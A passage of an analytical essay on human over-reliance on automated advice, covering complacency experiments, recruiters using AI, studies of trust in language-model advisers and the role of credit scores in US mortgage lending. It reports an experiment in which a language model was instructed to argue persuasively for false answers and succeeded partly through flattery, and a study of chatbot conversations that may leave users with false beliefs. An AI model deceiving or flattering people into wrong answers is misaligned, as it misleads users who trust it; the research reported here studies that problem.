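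The flight-simulator experiments don't meet this standard because they recorded key presses, not where people looked. Someone who checked the gauges every 30 seconds and missed two-thirds of the faults might have been dividing their attention sensibly. However, the people with variable automation caught far more faults and did not do significantly worse at steering or fuel management. If the others neglected the gauges to focus on those tasks, it is hard to see how they benefited.

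*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* addressed the objection by calculating the optimal way to divide attention in a simulation of this kind and applying the result to earlier data. The best strategy was the same whatever the automation's reliability. People with constant, highly reliable automation did monitor it less efficiently, which fits the original finding, but they became more efficient over time. If growing trust had been reducing their attention, they should have become less efficient, so the paper concludes that complacency does not explain their poor performance.

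The Berlin experiments come closer to passing this test because the software logged every reading that a student opened, and the researchers compared these with the readings that were strictly necessary. Some of the apparent decline in checking disappears in this comparison. In the 42-student experiment, students learned to check efficiently, opening fewer and fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential while still opening about 93.5% of the essential ones.

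But Manzey and colleagues treated complete verification as the ideal, without asking whether it was worth the time. By the threshold for when checking is worthwhile, it may not always have been. A student who began with no opinion of the aid and then saw 20 correct diagnoses should expect the next to be wrong about one time in 22. A wrong repair meant at least another minute of controlling the system by hand. Spread over 22 cases, that minute justifies less than three seconds of checking per case. A longer check was worthwhile only if the student cared enough about protecting the simulated crew's air supply. It would clearly be worthwhile in a real capsule, but less clearly so for a student paid a flat €70. A first failure also roughly doubles the expected error rate, so some of the extra checking after one was a correct response to evidence.

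None of these experiments fully shows that people checked less than an optimal observer would have, given the time and effort checking takes. The best evidence of a real lapse may come from the students who opened every reading but failed to take it in. They had already spent most of the time a proper check required, so saving time hardly justifies getting so little from the readings.

### Recruiters with better and worse AI

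The operators in these studies were watching for faults. Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, instead studied people whose own judgement was supposed to add to the machine's. He hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés and gave a random subset of the recruiters recommendations from an algorithm. According to an account quoted by Collins (2024) in *Human-AI collaboration*, the recruiters had to assess the applicants' mathematical ability, using data from an international test of adult skills.

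Recruiters with the higher-quality AI did worse than those with the lower-quality AI. According to Big Think's summary, they spent less time and effort on each résumé, tended to follow the recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice. Recruiters with the lower-quality AI stayed more alert and got better both at the task and at working with the AI.

People should check a better system less, so the drop in effort is not in itself complacency. The drop in accuracy is more surprising. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one AI is right 90% of the time and another 80%. Recruiters who always follow the better one will be right 90% of the time. Recruiters who override the worse one in a fifth of cases will beat them only if more than three-quarters of those overrides are right, which means catching more than three-quarters of its errors. So laziness among recruiters with the better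 AI can't be the only explanation. Those with the worse AI must also have improved on it considerably, or those with the better AI must have sometimes overridden it wrongly.

If recruiters merely pass on a good AI's recommendations, the employer could get the same accuracy by using the AI alone. Collins asks in his title whether it is better when the human is asleep at the wheel. It could be if the AI is accurate enough, at least on the cases where its accuracy has been established. The HBS AI Institute has since revisited Dell'Acqua's experiment in light of AI agents that write code, manage inboxes and carry out long tasks by themselves. The recruiters in the experiment had to look at a recommendation and act on it, but someone supervising an agent may not have to.

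### Effort as a matter of incentives

In Dell'Acqua's model, as in Aghion and Tirole's, people have less to gain from their own effort when their adviser is better, so recruiters may put in less effort even if they judge the AI correctly. Athey and colleagues model the same problem from the employer's side. An employer might want staff to stay engaged because they notice things the AI misses. Miller (2020) gives the example of driving, where a car's sensors cover every direction but a person may cope better with an erratic driver nearby.

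A simplified version with invented numbers shows how authority affects effort. Let *r* be the chance that the AI finds a good option. An employee who investigates may find an option they like better, worth *B* to them, while the AI's choice is worth only a fraction *α* of that. If neither finds anything, the employee gets nothing. When the AI has the final say, the employee's discovery matters only if the AI has found nothing, so making one is worth

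(1 − *r*)·*B*.

When the employee has the final say, they are in the position of Aghion and Tirole's boss and can replace the AI's choice with their own, so a discovery is worth

(1 − *rα*)·*B*.

If *r* is 0.9 and *α* is 0.5, a discovery is worth 0.1*B* under the first arrangement and 0.55*B* under the second. Improving the AI until *r* is 0.99 reduces the first figure to 0.01*B* but barely changes the second. An employer who wants people to keep investigating therefore has a reason to leave the decision with them, even if the AI would choose better on average.

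In their published abstract, Athey and colleagues add that such an employer may also adopt a biased AI. The simplified version suggests one way this could happen. If the AI's choices suit the employee less, so that *α* falls from 0.5 to 0.2, a discovery becomes worth 0.82*B* to an employee with the final say, who then works harder to replace the AI's recommendation.

On this account, showing recruiters a few of the AI's mistakes would help only those who had overestimated it. A recruiter who already knows that the AI errs, but gains nothing by finding the errors, would not check any more carefully. The employer would have to make checking worth the effort, for instance by planting some wrong recommendations and paying a bonus to recruiters who catch them.

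## Experiments on repeated advice from language models

The aids in these experiments gave only a verdict, but a language model can also argue for its verdict. A loan officer who doubts a chatbot's recommendation can ask for reasons, raise objections and get a fluent reply to each. Most experiments on how well chatbots persuade people use a single conversation with an unfamiliar chatbot, so they cannot show whether a good record makes people easier to persuade. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested this by giving people five conversations in a row with the same adviser.

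### Five conversations with one adviser

Participants first answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general facts, and rated their confidence in each answer. One question was how smooth the Earth would be, compared with a billiard ball, if the two were the same size. Participants did no better than chance on the questions overall.

Participants then discussed five of the questions with an adviser in a chat window, for up to five minutes each. The adviser was usually a language model instructed to argue as persuasively as it could for a particular answer, true or false. Over the first four conversations it was right every time, half the time or never. In the fifth it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant switched to its answer.

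The first three experiments used undergraduates and the fourth used paid adults recruited online. In Experiments 1 and 2, participants had little confidence in their answer to the fifth question. In Experiment 3, the researchers chose the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence, so everyone who switched gave up a right answer. In Experiment 4, participants were confident about the fifth question but wrong half the time. The table shows how many switched.

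| Experiment and adviser | People | Feedback after each conversation | Switched, adviser always right before | Switched, adviser right half the time | Switched, adviser always wrong before |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, language model | 123 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, language model | 128 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, language model | 106 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, language model | 97 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
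| 4, language model | 140 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, another participant | 123 | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3 is the best test of feedback because it randomly assigned who learned the right answer after each conversation. With feedback, people followed the model that had always been right far more often than the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, they followed the consistently wrong model ten percentage points more often, but each group had only about 50 people, so the margin of error was roughly 20 points either way. That gap could easily be chance, and the experiment could also have missed a modest benefit from a good record. Still, the record mattered much more when people could see it.

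Another 217 people in Experiment 3 saw only a one-line hint naming an answer, with no conversation. With feedback, 25% followed a source that had always been right and 6% followed one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, 19% and 16% did. Since bare hints produced the same pattern, people may have learned whether the adviser's answers were worth following without building rapport. Conversation had a separate effect, persuading 42% of people overall, compared with 17% for hints. Flattery was the only tactic in the model's opening message that predicted success, though the researchers did not vary it at random.

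People without feedback resisted some of the errors. When they disagreed with the model during the first four conversations of Experiment 3, they switched to its answer 81% of the time when it was right and 48% of the time when it was wrong. But resisting a false answer did not make them warier of the model in the fifth conversation. Jones and colleagues suggest that people were confident enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the model was unreliable. In the usual account of complacency, operators check more after they notice an error. Here, people seemed to need someone else to confirm the error first, and a loan officer may wait years for that confirmation or never get it.

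### How much of this was over-reliance

Following wrong advice is not over-reliance if the evidence favoured the adviser. A participant who began with a uniform prior and saw the adviser answer four out of four questions correctly should expect it to be right five times in six. Participants' own confidence was a much weaker guide, since 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who knew this and confidently disagreed with the adviser should start from odds of five to one in the adviser's favour, adjust for the 55% chance that their own answer was right, and end at about four to one, or an 80% chance that the adviser was right. So the 67% who switched to the adviser's answer in Experiment 3 made a reasonable choice, although that answer was wrong. The researchers had picked the question because the participant had answered it correctly.

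After four wrong answers, the same calculation gives the adviser about a 14% chance of being right, so nobody should have switched to its answer, but 21% did. The clearest over-reliance came in Experiment 1, where participants were unsure of their own answer to the fifth question and 61% switched to the answer of a model they had just seen fail four times. Many of them did so without much trust in the model, since participants in this group rated its reliability at 2.5 out of 7.

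A stronger starting belief could excuse some of this. Suppose someone expects chatbots to be right 90% of the time and gives that expectation the weight of 20 cases. After four straight errors, they should still expect 75% accuracy. But if the 90% figure were correct, four straight errors would happen only once in 10,000 times, so a careful person might suspect that something was wrong with this particular chatbot. Participants were poor at working out what was wrong. They rated honest error (an incompetent friend, in Sobel's terms) and deliberate instruction to mislead (an enemy) as about equally likely.

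### Reliance that begins high

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in language models is "lost rather than gained". They had expected participants to be wary at first and to defer more as the adviser proved reliable, but reliance was high from the first conversation. In Experiment 4, language models persuaded 83% of the people who initially disagreed with them on the first question. The figure after four correct answers was 90%, not a significant rise. In Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, reliance showed no consistent trend. Reliance fell when feedback exposed errors. In Experiment 1, the always-wrong model persuaded 56% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation and 35% in the fourth.

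That conclusion may be slightly too strong. In Experiment 4, the last conversation was a harder test than the first, because the model was usually defending a true answer in the first but only half the time in the last. When the researchers compared first and last conversations with the same mix of true and false answers, the model's success rose from 74% to 90% after a perfect record, a gain of 16 points, and fell to 55% after a half-right record, a loss of 19. However, the researchers had not planned this comparison, and the gain was only marginally significant when they used a larger set of first conversations.

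Participants had probably used chatbots before the experiment, although this adviser was new to them. Jones and colleagues cite a figure of more than 700 million weekly users for ChatGPT, and 94% of the people who talked to a language model in Experiment 4 correctly identified it as an AI. Their high initial reliance may be the result of months or years of earlier use, in which case much of the growth in reliance happened before the experiment began.

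A switching rate near 90% also has little room to rise. Deference could still grow in ways this design cannot measure, because participants had to hold every conversation and submit every answer themselves. A loan officer who already follows nine in ten recommendations, for example, can defer more by no longer opening the files or by letting the system handle larger loans.

Experiment 4 also compared language models with people. Some participants played the adviser and argued for whichever answer the researchers assigned them. Across all conversations, including those that began in agreement, the people being advised ended up with the language model's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. A perfect record raised a language model's success in the last conversation by 35 points compared with a record of being right half the time. For human advisers, the difference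 was 6 points, which could be due to chance.

The quality of the explanations is a more likely cause of this than a general faith in machines. The researchers did not tell participants what kind of adviser they had, and those with a human adviser guessed "AI" about half the time. Even when defending a right answer, human advisers made false statements in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the language model. One human adviser told a participant that Mount Everest was less than a mile tall. People give an adviser less credit for a right answer reached by bad reasoning. The human advisers were lay people with no special knowledge of the questions, so a chatbot might have less of an advantage over a doctor or an experienced loan officer.

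### Stated beliefs that do not move

In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) asked people what they believed about an AI as well as recording what they did, whereas Jones and colleagues inferred reliance from behaviour. The 240 paid participants used one simulated AI for three tasks: spotting grammatical errors (where the AI was right 30% of the time), planning a day's travel (60%) and answering questions about images (90%). Each task had ten questions. For each question, participants chose whether to answer themselves or let the AI answer, and then saw the correct answer. They then rated, on a slider from 0 to 100, how likely they thought the AI was to be right next time.

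Over the resulting 7,200 trials, people adjusted their stated beliefs in the right direction, but only about half as far as Bayesian updating required. They also carried beliefs between tasks. Someone who finished one task ten points more optimistic about the AI began the next about three or four points more optimistic. Biswas and colleagues treat a complete reset as the rational response, although some carry-over seems sensible when a single system does all three tasks. Carry-over becomes a risk when accuracy varies widely between tasks, as it did here. A bank that trusts a vendor's software to read payslips might extend that trust to the same vendor's predictions of default.

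The average combines two very different kinds of response. In their August 2026 reanalysis of the same data, Biswas and colleagues set aside the 67.3% of trials in which the stated belief did not move. In the remaining trials, beliefs moved about 95% as far as the Bayesian benchmark. Averaged together, these responses can look like everyone updating too little. In an invented example where the evidence warrants a change of six points, the average change is three points whether everyone moves three or half the group moves six and the other half doesn't move.

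However, a participant's belief may change even when the slider doesn't move. A participant who rounds to the nearest ten, for example, might report 70, 70, 70 and 80 as their confidence in the AI rises from 70 to 72, 74 and then 76. Three small changes in belief would then look like two failures to learn and one large change. Rounding also inflates the changes that participants do report, which is one reason the 95% figure is not evidence that people learn almost perfectly once they pay attention. Fatigue could have a similar effect, since participants had to report their belief after every trial.

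Leaving the slider alone was often close to correct. If a participant believes, with the confidence that 20 cases would justify, that the AI is 80% accurate, one more success should raise that estimate by about one point, and a failure should lower it by about four. Participants did change their stated beliefs more often when the outcome was surprising. But the small size of the expected changes does not justify the behavior of participants who never moved the slider in any of the 30 trials, because the outcomes they saw were, on average, just as surprising as those everyone else saw. Their stated beliefs were off by about 30 points at both the start and the end of a task, while other participants reduced their average error from about 31 points to 21.

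### Following chatbot users over weeks and months

These experiments lasted a single session, so they can show that feedback changes reliance within an hour, but not whether someone gradually stops checking over two years of daily use. The incentives also differ from those in a real job. Jones and colleagues paid nothing for correct answers, and Biswas and colleagues offered a bonus of up to £3. A loan officer with a job to protect might check more carefully than these participants, or less carefully after thousands of files.

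Few of the longer studies measure reliance on advice. In a review in *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe trials lasting three to twelve weeks, most of which tracked outcomes such as loneliness, attachment or how much people disclosed about themselves. They also point out that participants drop out, and that people who know someone is logging their conversations may behave differently.

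The results do not show that people's relationships with chatbots steadily deepen. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) reports that in an earlier three-week study of 118 people, participants liked the social chatbot Mitsuku less over time and told it less about themselves. Mitsuku was far less capable than current models. But in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), a month-long trial, an AI designed to seek a relationship with its users also lost some of its appeal. It lifted people's mood at first, but the effect faded with repeated conversations.

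In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues (2026) had 992 people discuss relationship problems with a language model every day for five days. Some used a version that remembered earlier conversations or drew on a survey about their lives. Views of the model's competence, usefulness and closeness changed mainly with repeated use, and personalisation mattered less. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so it could not separate the effect of the conversations from the effect of answering the same questions every day. The researchers tested for over-reliance only after the last session, by checking whether people would accept impossible suggestions from the AI, so they could compare versions of the model but could not tell whether over-reliance had grown.

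Over longer periods, many people stop using chatbots. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service for talking to AI characters, and tried to reach them again about a year later. Only 439 replied, and 108 of those no longer used chatbots. A survey of current users would miss these 108 people, which can make reliance seem to grow. For example, if ten people each consult a chatbot about four decisions a week, and then five quit while the other five start consulting it about six, average use among the remaining users rises by half, but total use falls from 40 decisions a week to 30.

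The largest body of evidence from ordinary use comes from Anthropic, which develops Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used Claude to classify 1.5 million conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for conversations that could leave users with false beliefs, or in which users handed over moral judgements or personal decisions. They call this "disempowerment potential", but stress that deference alone does not qualify, since people can sensibly defer to a good adviser. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. Moderate or severe cases made up about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but less than 1% of those about software development. In some cases, users asked for the exact words to send to a partner and accepted the model's draft unchanged. A few came back to say they regretted sending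 it.

Sharma and colleagues looked for a trend in more than 500,000 earlier conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or down. The share they classified as having moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, most sharply from about June 2025. It also rose within the topics where the problem was most common, so a shift towards those topics cannot explain all of the increase. People may have grown more comfortable asking Claude for advice as they used it more, which would be expected if deference accumulates with use.

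But the researchers note that the mix of people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations in one month. Of these, 100 are worrying, and most of the rest were rated to complain about poor answers. If better models reduce the other 900 to 400, the worrying share doubles from 10% to 20% even though nobody has become more deferential. The analysis also did not follow individual users, so it cannot show whether anyone deferred more in their second year than in their first.

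Users gave a thumbs up to conversations with disempowerment potential more often than to the average conversation. But ratings were well below average when the user had acted on the model's words and the conversation contained signs of regret. Most people rate a conversation before they have time to find out whether the advice was any good.

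## Credit scores in US mortgage lending, 1995–2008

Mortgages leave a better record than chatbot conversations because lenders keep what they knew about each borrower and the interest rate they charged, and they usually find out within a couple of years whether the borrower is paying. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2009) used such records to measure how heavily American lenders relied on credit scores and how well models built on those scores predicted defaults. Between 1997 and 2006, lenders relied increasingly on the scores while the predictions got worse.

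### What a credit score predicts

A credit history score condenses a person's record of borrowing into one number. *Credit Risk, Credit Scoring, and the Performance of Home Mortgages*, a July 1996 Federal Reserve article by Avery, Bostic and colleagues, describes how analysts build one. They sort a large set of credit files by whether each person went on to pay as agreed. They then weight the earlier information in the files, such as late payments, bankruptcies and the number of credit lines, to best separate the people who paid from those who did not. Applying the weights to a new applicant's file gives the score.

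The best-known American credit scores are FICO scores, from Fair, Isaac and Company. Nearly all fall between 500 and 800, and a higher score means a safer borrower. As Rajan and colleagues explain, a FICO score ranks people by their chance of credit trouble within two years, from one missed payment to bankruptcy. It doesn't take income or savings into account. Because the score only ranks people, lenders and rating agencies use a separate model to forecast how many will default, which combines the score with facts such as the loan-to-value ratio (the loan as a percentage of the house's value).

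Lenders had used credit scoring for decades on car loans and credit cards, but for mortgages they still depended on underwriters, the staff who read an application and judge whether it is sound. Underwriters were slow and expensive, and they disagreed about which applicants were risky.

To see how well a credit score could predict late payments, Avery and colleagues obtained data on almost all the mortgages with up-to-date payments in September 1994 at three of the country's largest lenders. They followed the loans for a year and counted how many fell at least 30 days behind. The table shows the results for new fixed-rate loans. Conventional loans have no government insurance or guarantee.

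| Score range | Share of conventional loans | Conventional loans that fell behind | Share of government-backed loans | Government-backed loans that fell behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.5% | 4.4% | 12.8% | 10.9% |
| Medium | 4.9% | 1.7% | 16.7% | 4.0% |
| High | 93.6% | 0.2% | 70.5% | 0.9% |

The score clearly separated riskier borrowers from safer ones, but most people with low scores paid on time. A lender that refused every low-scoring applicant for a conventional loan would have turned away about 22 reliable borrowers for each one who fell behind.

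This was good evidence for using a score, but it was less direct than it looks. The study used a score that the credit bureau Equifax had designed for mortgages, and Avery and colleagues chose its low, medium and high ranges to match the shares of borrowers in the corresponding FICO ranges. The economy was also doing well that year. More importantly, lenders had already approved every loan in the sample. If underwriters had read the files of low-scoring applicants and refused the worst of them, the 4.4% describes only the low-scoring applicants they were willing to accept. Like the bank's file of corrected payslip figures, the 4.4% reflects both the system and the people working alongside it.

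Avery and colleagues gave two warnings that turned out to matter. Lenders who relied too heavily on scores might overlook special circumstances, such as a recent illness. Lenders would also need to keep testing scoring models, because model developers reported that accuracy declined over time.

### How a cut-off became a rule for the whole market

American lenders sell many of the mortgages they make to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, two companies that the federal government set up to keep money flowing into housing. The companies hold some of these loans and bundle others into securities that they sell to investors, a process called securitisation. Because they buy so many loans, their instructions reach thousands of lenders.

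Poon (2009), in *From New Deal institutions to capital markets*, traces how those instructions came to include FICO scores. The two companies had previously controlled quality with thick books of underwriting rules, but lenders interpreted the rules differently, so one lender's A-minus loan could resemble another's B. Brokers who earned commission on each loan also helped assemble the credit reports and could make an applicant's record look better. Freddie Mac wanted a measure of credit history that brokers could not alter. In July 1995 it wrote to lenders recommending the scores, and it built them into Loan Prospector, its new software for assessing applications. Its studies had found that borrowers with scores below 620 were 18 times as likely to face foreclosure as those with scores above 660.

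Fannie Mae adopted the same thresholds in October. A former Fair Isaac specialist told Poon that Fannie Mae had little choice, because lenders were sending it loans that Freddie Mac had already turned down. A buyer in that position has to start using the score even if it doubts its accuracy.

At first, the credit score mainly determined how closely lenders reviewed an applicant. In its original guidance, quoted in Bubb and Kaufman's *Securitization and Moral Hazard*, Freddie Mac asked lenders for a basic review of applicants with scores above 660, a comprehensive one between 620 and 660, and a particularly detailed one below 620. It told them to treat a score below 620 as a strong sign of unwillingness to repay unless there were extenuating circumstances. But neither Freddie Mac nor Fannie Mae refused to buy loans to borrowers with scores below 620, and Fannie Mae told lenders in 1997 that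 it set no minimum score.

The threshold became more binding once it was written into contracts and software. Lenders who sold loans to the two companies had agreed to follow their guidance and could lose the right to sell to them if they ignored it. In the software, predicted risk changed smoothly with the score, but an extra rule applied to anyone below 620. An applicant with 620 was therefore noticeably more likely to receive an "accept" than a nearly identical applicant with 619. An "accept" usually ended the process. Otherwise, the software referred the application to an underwriter, who might ask for more documents or interview the applicant.

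Standard & Poor's, a rating agency that grades securities by how likely investors are to be repaid, then helped spread the scores to the part of the market that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did not control. According to Poon, the agency offered to validate other companies' underwriting software and used FICO scores in its tests, which gave those companies a reason to include the scores too. In 1998, about half of prime mortgages and 30% of riskier ones had a credit score in their underwriting files, and by 2003 nearly all did.

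By then the score was hard to abandon. Around 2000, after a political controversy over the formula's secrecy, Fannie Mae stopped using FICO scores in its software's risk calculation, but lenders still had to submit a score with every application. Poon infers that investors needed the scores to compare different companies' securities. Much of the score's value now came from its widespread use.

Poon also describes a shift from using the score to screen out bad risks, as Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had done, to using it to set a price for each level of risk. Lenders in the subprime market, which served people with poor credit records, responded to a low score by charging a higher interest rate instead of looking more closely at the borrower. One of them, First Franklin, had the slogan "Score it, price it, close it".

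### Interest rates and defaults, 1997–2006

Rajan and colleagues studied subprime mortgages that lenders had sold to investors. Over the ten years they covered, lenders went from selling about 30% of new subprime loans to selling almost 85%.

The study measured reliance by testing how well a simple formula, using only the FICO score and the loan-to-value ratio, could predict the interest rates on each year's loans. The formula accounted for 3% of the variation in rates in 1997 and almost 50% by 2006. The spread of rates among people with the same score also shrank, by about 6.8% a year for scores below 600 and about 2.5% a year for higher scores.

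Unlike a follow rate, this measure concerns the price of a loan rather than the decision to make it, and it combines the influence of the score with that of the loan-to-value ratio. Some of the rise must also reflect lenders that did not use scores in 1997 and later adopted them. The spread of rates narrowed most for low scores even after Rajan and colleagues allowed for changes in other loan terms, which suggests that the industry's standardisation of contracts does not fully explain the narrowing.

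To measure reliability, they fitted a default model to loans from 1997 to 2000, using the credit score, loan-to-value ratio, interest rate, loan type and how much paperwork the borrower had provided. They used it to predict how many borrowers would default within two years on loans from 2001 to 2006. It predicted too few defaults for every year's loans, and the gap widened over time. For 2004 loans, it predicted a default rate of about 6%, but the actual rate was 13.9%. For 2006 loans, its prediction was 25.5 percentage points too low. The errors were largest for borrowers with low scores and high loan-to-value ratios.

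These figures come from the January 2009 draft. The published version, *The failure of models that predict failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015), has the same central finding. It also finds that the interest rate on a loan became a worse predictor of default as securitisation increased. Over the same period, lenders were basing interest rates more heavily on what they reported to investors.

### Why the same score came to describe worse borrowers

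Rajan and colleagues explain the two trends by distinguishing hard information from soft information. Hard information, such as a credit score, is easy to document and pass on. Soft information is what a loan officer learns by talking to the applicant or reading the file closely, for example that the applicant's job looks insecure or that an appraiser has inflated the value of the house. A distant investor cannot verify soft information.

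Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people with the same score apply for mortgages, and ten of them would default if they got loans. A loan officer who reads the files spots six of the ten and refuses them. The lender makes 94 loans, four borrowers default, and a model fitted to these loans will associate that score with a default rate of 4.3%. If the lender then stops reading files, all 100 people get loans and ten default. The default rate has more than doubled, even though the applicants and Fair Isaac's formula are the same.

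Selling loans can remove a lender's incentive to read applicants' files. Suppose reading a file costs $600 and each default costs whoever owns the loan $50,000. Spotting six defaulters in 100 applicants saves an average of $3,000 per file, so a lender that keeps all its loans should read every file. But if the lender sells a randomly chosen share of its loans at a price that depends only on hard information, the buyers bear that share of the losses. At the 1997 level of about 30%, reading a file still saves the lender $2,100. At the 2006 level of about 85%, it saves $450, less than it costs. These percentages are market averages, and individual lenders would have reached the point where reading cost more than it saved at different times. Even if investors suspected this, they couldn't prevent it by paying more for carefully screened loans, because any lender could claim to have screened them.

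In this account, lenders rely on the score because the people paying them look at little else, not because lenders have come to think more highly of it. This reliance removes the human check that had made the score's record look so good. Unlike the manager who abolished the payslip checks, a lender can stop reading files without misjudging the score.

Two tests support the explanation. First, soft information should matter most when a borrower has provided little paperwork, so Rajan and colleagues compared loans with full documentation of income and assets to loans with partial or no documentation. The average errors were about the same for loans made in 2001 and 2002, but from 2003 they were substantially larger for the loans with less paperwork. Both kinds of loan faced similar local conditions, since they were common in mostly the same neighbourhoods.

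The second was a placebo test, which repeats an analysis where the supposed cause is missing. If growing securitisation was making the models fail, a model should do well when it is trained and tested on loans from years when lenders sold fewer of them. Rajan and colleagues used loans from 1997 and 1998 to predict defaults on 1999 loans with limited paperwork, and loans from 1997 to 1999 to predict defaults on those from 2000. The errors averaged close to zero. Default models could evidently predict a year ahead, at least while house prices were rising.

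### Loans on either side of 620

Keys, Mukherjee and colleagues (2008) tested the mechanism more precisely in *Did Securitization Lead to Lax Screening?* by comparing borrowers with nearly identical credit scores. They reasoned that investors were more willing to buy loans to borrowers just above 620 than just below it. If the prospect of a sale makes lenders careless, borrowers at 620 should default more than borrowers at 619, despite their slightly higher scores.

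The data covered more than a million home loans that lenders had sold between 2001 and 2006. Among loans with limited paperwork, there were more than twice as many just above a credit score of 620 as just below it. Borrowers just above 620 were also about 0.5 to 1 percentage point more likely to default within two years, compared with an average default rate of 5%. For fully documented loans, the number jumped at 600 instead, and default rates did not differ significantly between the two sides. That fits the idea that lenders had less to gain from extra screening when the paperwork was complete.

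Bubb and Kaufman accept that lenders looked less closely at applicants above 620 but dispute the reason. In their model, investigating an applicant has a fixed cost, so a lender should do it only when the chance of default is high enough. Even a lender that keeps all its loans will stop investigating above some score. People just above that score will default more often than people just below it, because the lender hasn't screened out the riskiest of them. On this view, Freddie Mac's guidance to read files more carefully below 620 is enough to explain the jump in defaults just above that score.

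The two explanations differ on whether lenders sold a larger share of their loans above the cut-off. The main dataset that Keys and colleagues used contained only loans that lenders had sold, so it could not settle this. Bubb and Kaufman used data that also included loans lenders had kept. They found jumps in the number of loans and in the default rate at both 620 and 660, but no jump in the share sold. The difference in screening at the cut-offs also persisted in 2008 and 2009, after the private market for mortgage securities had shut down.

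Keys and colleagues supported their case with a natural experiment. Georgia and New Jersey briefly enforced strict laws against predatory lending, which were thought to make loans harder to sell, and the differences around a score of 620 shrank until the states relaxed the laws. Bubb and Kaufman responded that the laws also restricted risky lending directly and that the share of loans sold did not change. The two teams also disagreed about whether to pool loans sold to Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac with loans sold to private investors. Bubb and Kaufman defended pooling on the grounds that at least 18% of the loans in one of their samples had belonged to both kinds of buyer at different times.

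Keys, Seru and Vig (2012), in *Lender Screening and the Role of Securitization*, again concluded, using data on both sold and bank-held loans, that securitisation had affected the screening of subprime loans with limited paperwork. They cited both how quickly lenders could sell a loan and the share of loans they sold. Bubb and Kaufman (2014), in *Securitization and moral hazard*, maintained that the credit-score cut-offs cannot be used to tell whether securitisation made lenders careless.

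Bubb and Kaufman make the stronger argument about what a jump at 620 can prove, because the guidance gave lenders a reason to change their behaviour at that score whether or not they planned to sell the loans. But both teams' results imply that lenders accepted a passing score in place of a careful reading of the file, and that careful reading had been catching bad loans. In Bubb and Kaufman's account this need not be over-reliance, since a sensible lender accepts a few more defaults just above the cut-off to save the cost of reading thousands of files. The trends that Rajan and colleagues found do not depend on the cut-off, so the dispute does not undermine them, though it does weaken the evidence that selling loans was the cause.

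### The economy as a rival explanation

House prices are the obvious alternative explanation. Avery and colleagues pointed out in 1996 that a borrower who loses a job will normally sell the house and repay the loan, as long as the house is worth more than the debt. When prices fall, the same job loss can end in default. A loan for 95% of a home's value is fairly safe if prices rise by 10% a year and dangerous if they drop by 10%, but the loan-to-value ratio in a default model is the same in both cases.

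Falling house prices cannot explain the early errors. The national index did not drop below its level of two years earlier until August 2007, so prices rose during the first two years of loans made in 2004 or before, yet the model still underpredicted defaults on those loans. Rajan and colleagues tried to correct the model for later loans by refitting it each year to include all earlier loans, and then by also giving it the actual change in house prices in the borrower's state over the following two years.

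| Default model | Average error, 2005 loans | Average error, 2006 loans |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted only to 1997–2000 loans | 14.7 points | 25.5 points |
| Refitted each year | 8.3 points | 15.1 points |
| Refitted each year and given later house prices | 4.9 points | 6.1 points |

After allowing for house prices, 59% of the refitted model's error remained for 2005 loans and 40% for 2006 loans, roughly half overall. Both corrections used information that no lender had at the time. The house-price adjustment used future prices, and the refitted model for 2005 used the two-year outcomes of loans made in 2004, some of which nobody would know until the end of 2006. A lender that updated its model diligently would have had to use older data and would probably have done worse.

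The remaining half is a rough measure of the damage done by relying on scores. It could be too high, because statewide prices miss local collapses and the model did not include unemployment. It could also be too low, because the model was refitted each year and so learned from loans made after many lenders had presumably stopped reading files, which would hide part of the effect. And if careless lending helped inflate house prices and then bring them down, the correction attributes to house prices some of the error that the lending caused.

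Kiefer and Mayock (2020), in *Why Do Models That Predict Failure Fail?*, more directly challenge the explanation that private securitisation broke the models. They used millions of loans made between 2004 and 2016, including prime loans and loans that lenders had kept. Private securitisation of mortgages collapsed around 2008 and had not recovered, yet models of later loans still lost accuracy rapidly when applied to loans from other years. Those models should have worked if securitisation had been the cause. Both standard statistical models and machine-learning methods, which can find more complicated patterns, had this problem.

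Kiefer and Mayock blame the changing economy. The information lenders have about a borrower at the start of a loan predicts default partly because it is related to later events, such as the borrower losing a job, and that relationship changes from year to year. They support this with survey data that track American households' finances over time.

Their results show that default models can fail without a boom in private securitisation, but not that securitisation was harmless before 2008. A changing economy can make models predict too many or too few defaults, whereas a loss of soft information should make them predict too few, mostly among borrowers whose files contained useful soft information. Rajan and colleagues found that second pattern before house prices fell, and they still found larger errors for loans with less paperwork after allowing for house prices. Both causes seem to have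 contributed. The economy probably accounts for much of the error on 2005 and 2006 loans, while the loss of soft information better explains why the errors appeared earlier and where they were concentrated.

How to repair a model depends on why it failed. If the economy is the problem, training on both good and bad years should help. Kiefer and Mayock found that this generally made the standard models more stable, though it did little for the machine-learning method they tested. If lenders have changed how they choose borrowers, Rajan and colleagues warn that a longer history could make predictions worse, because it includes loans from a time when someone still read the loan files.

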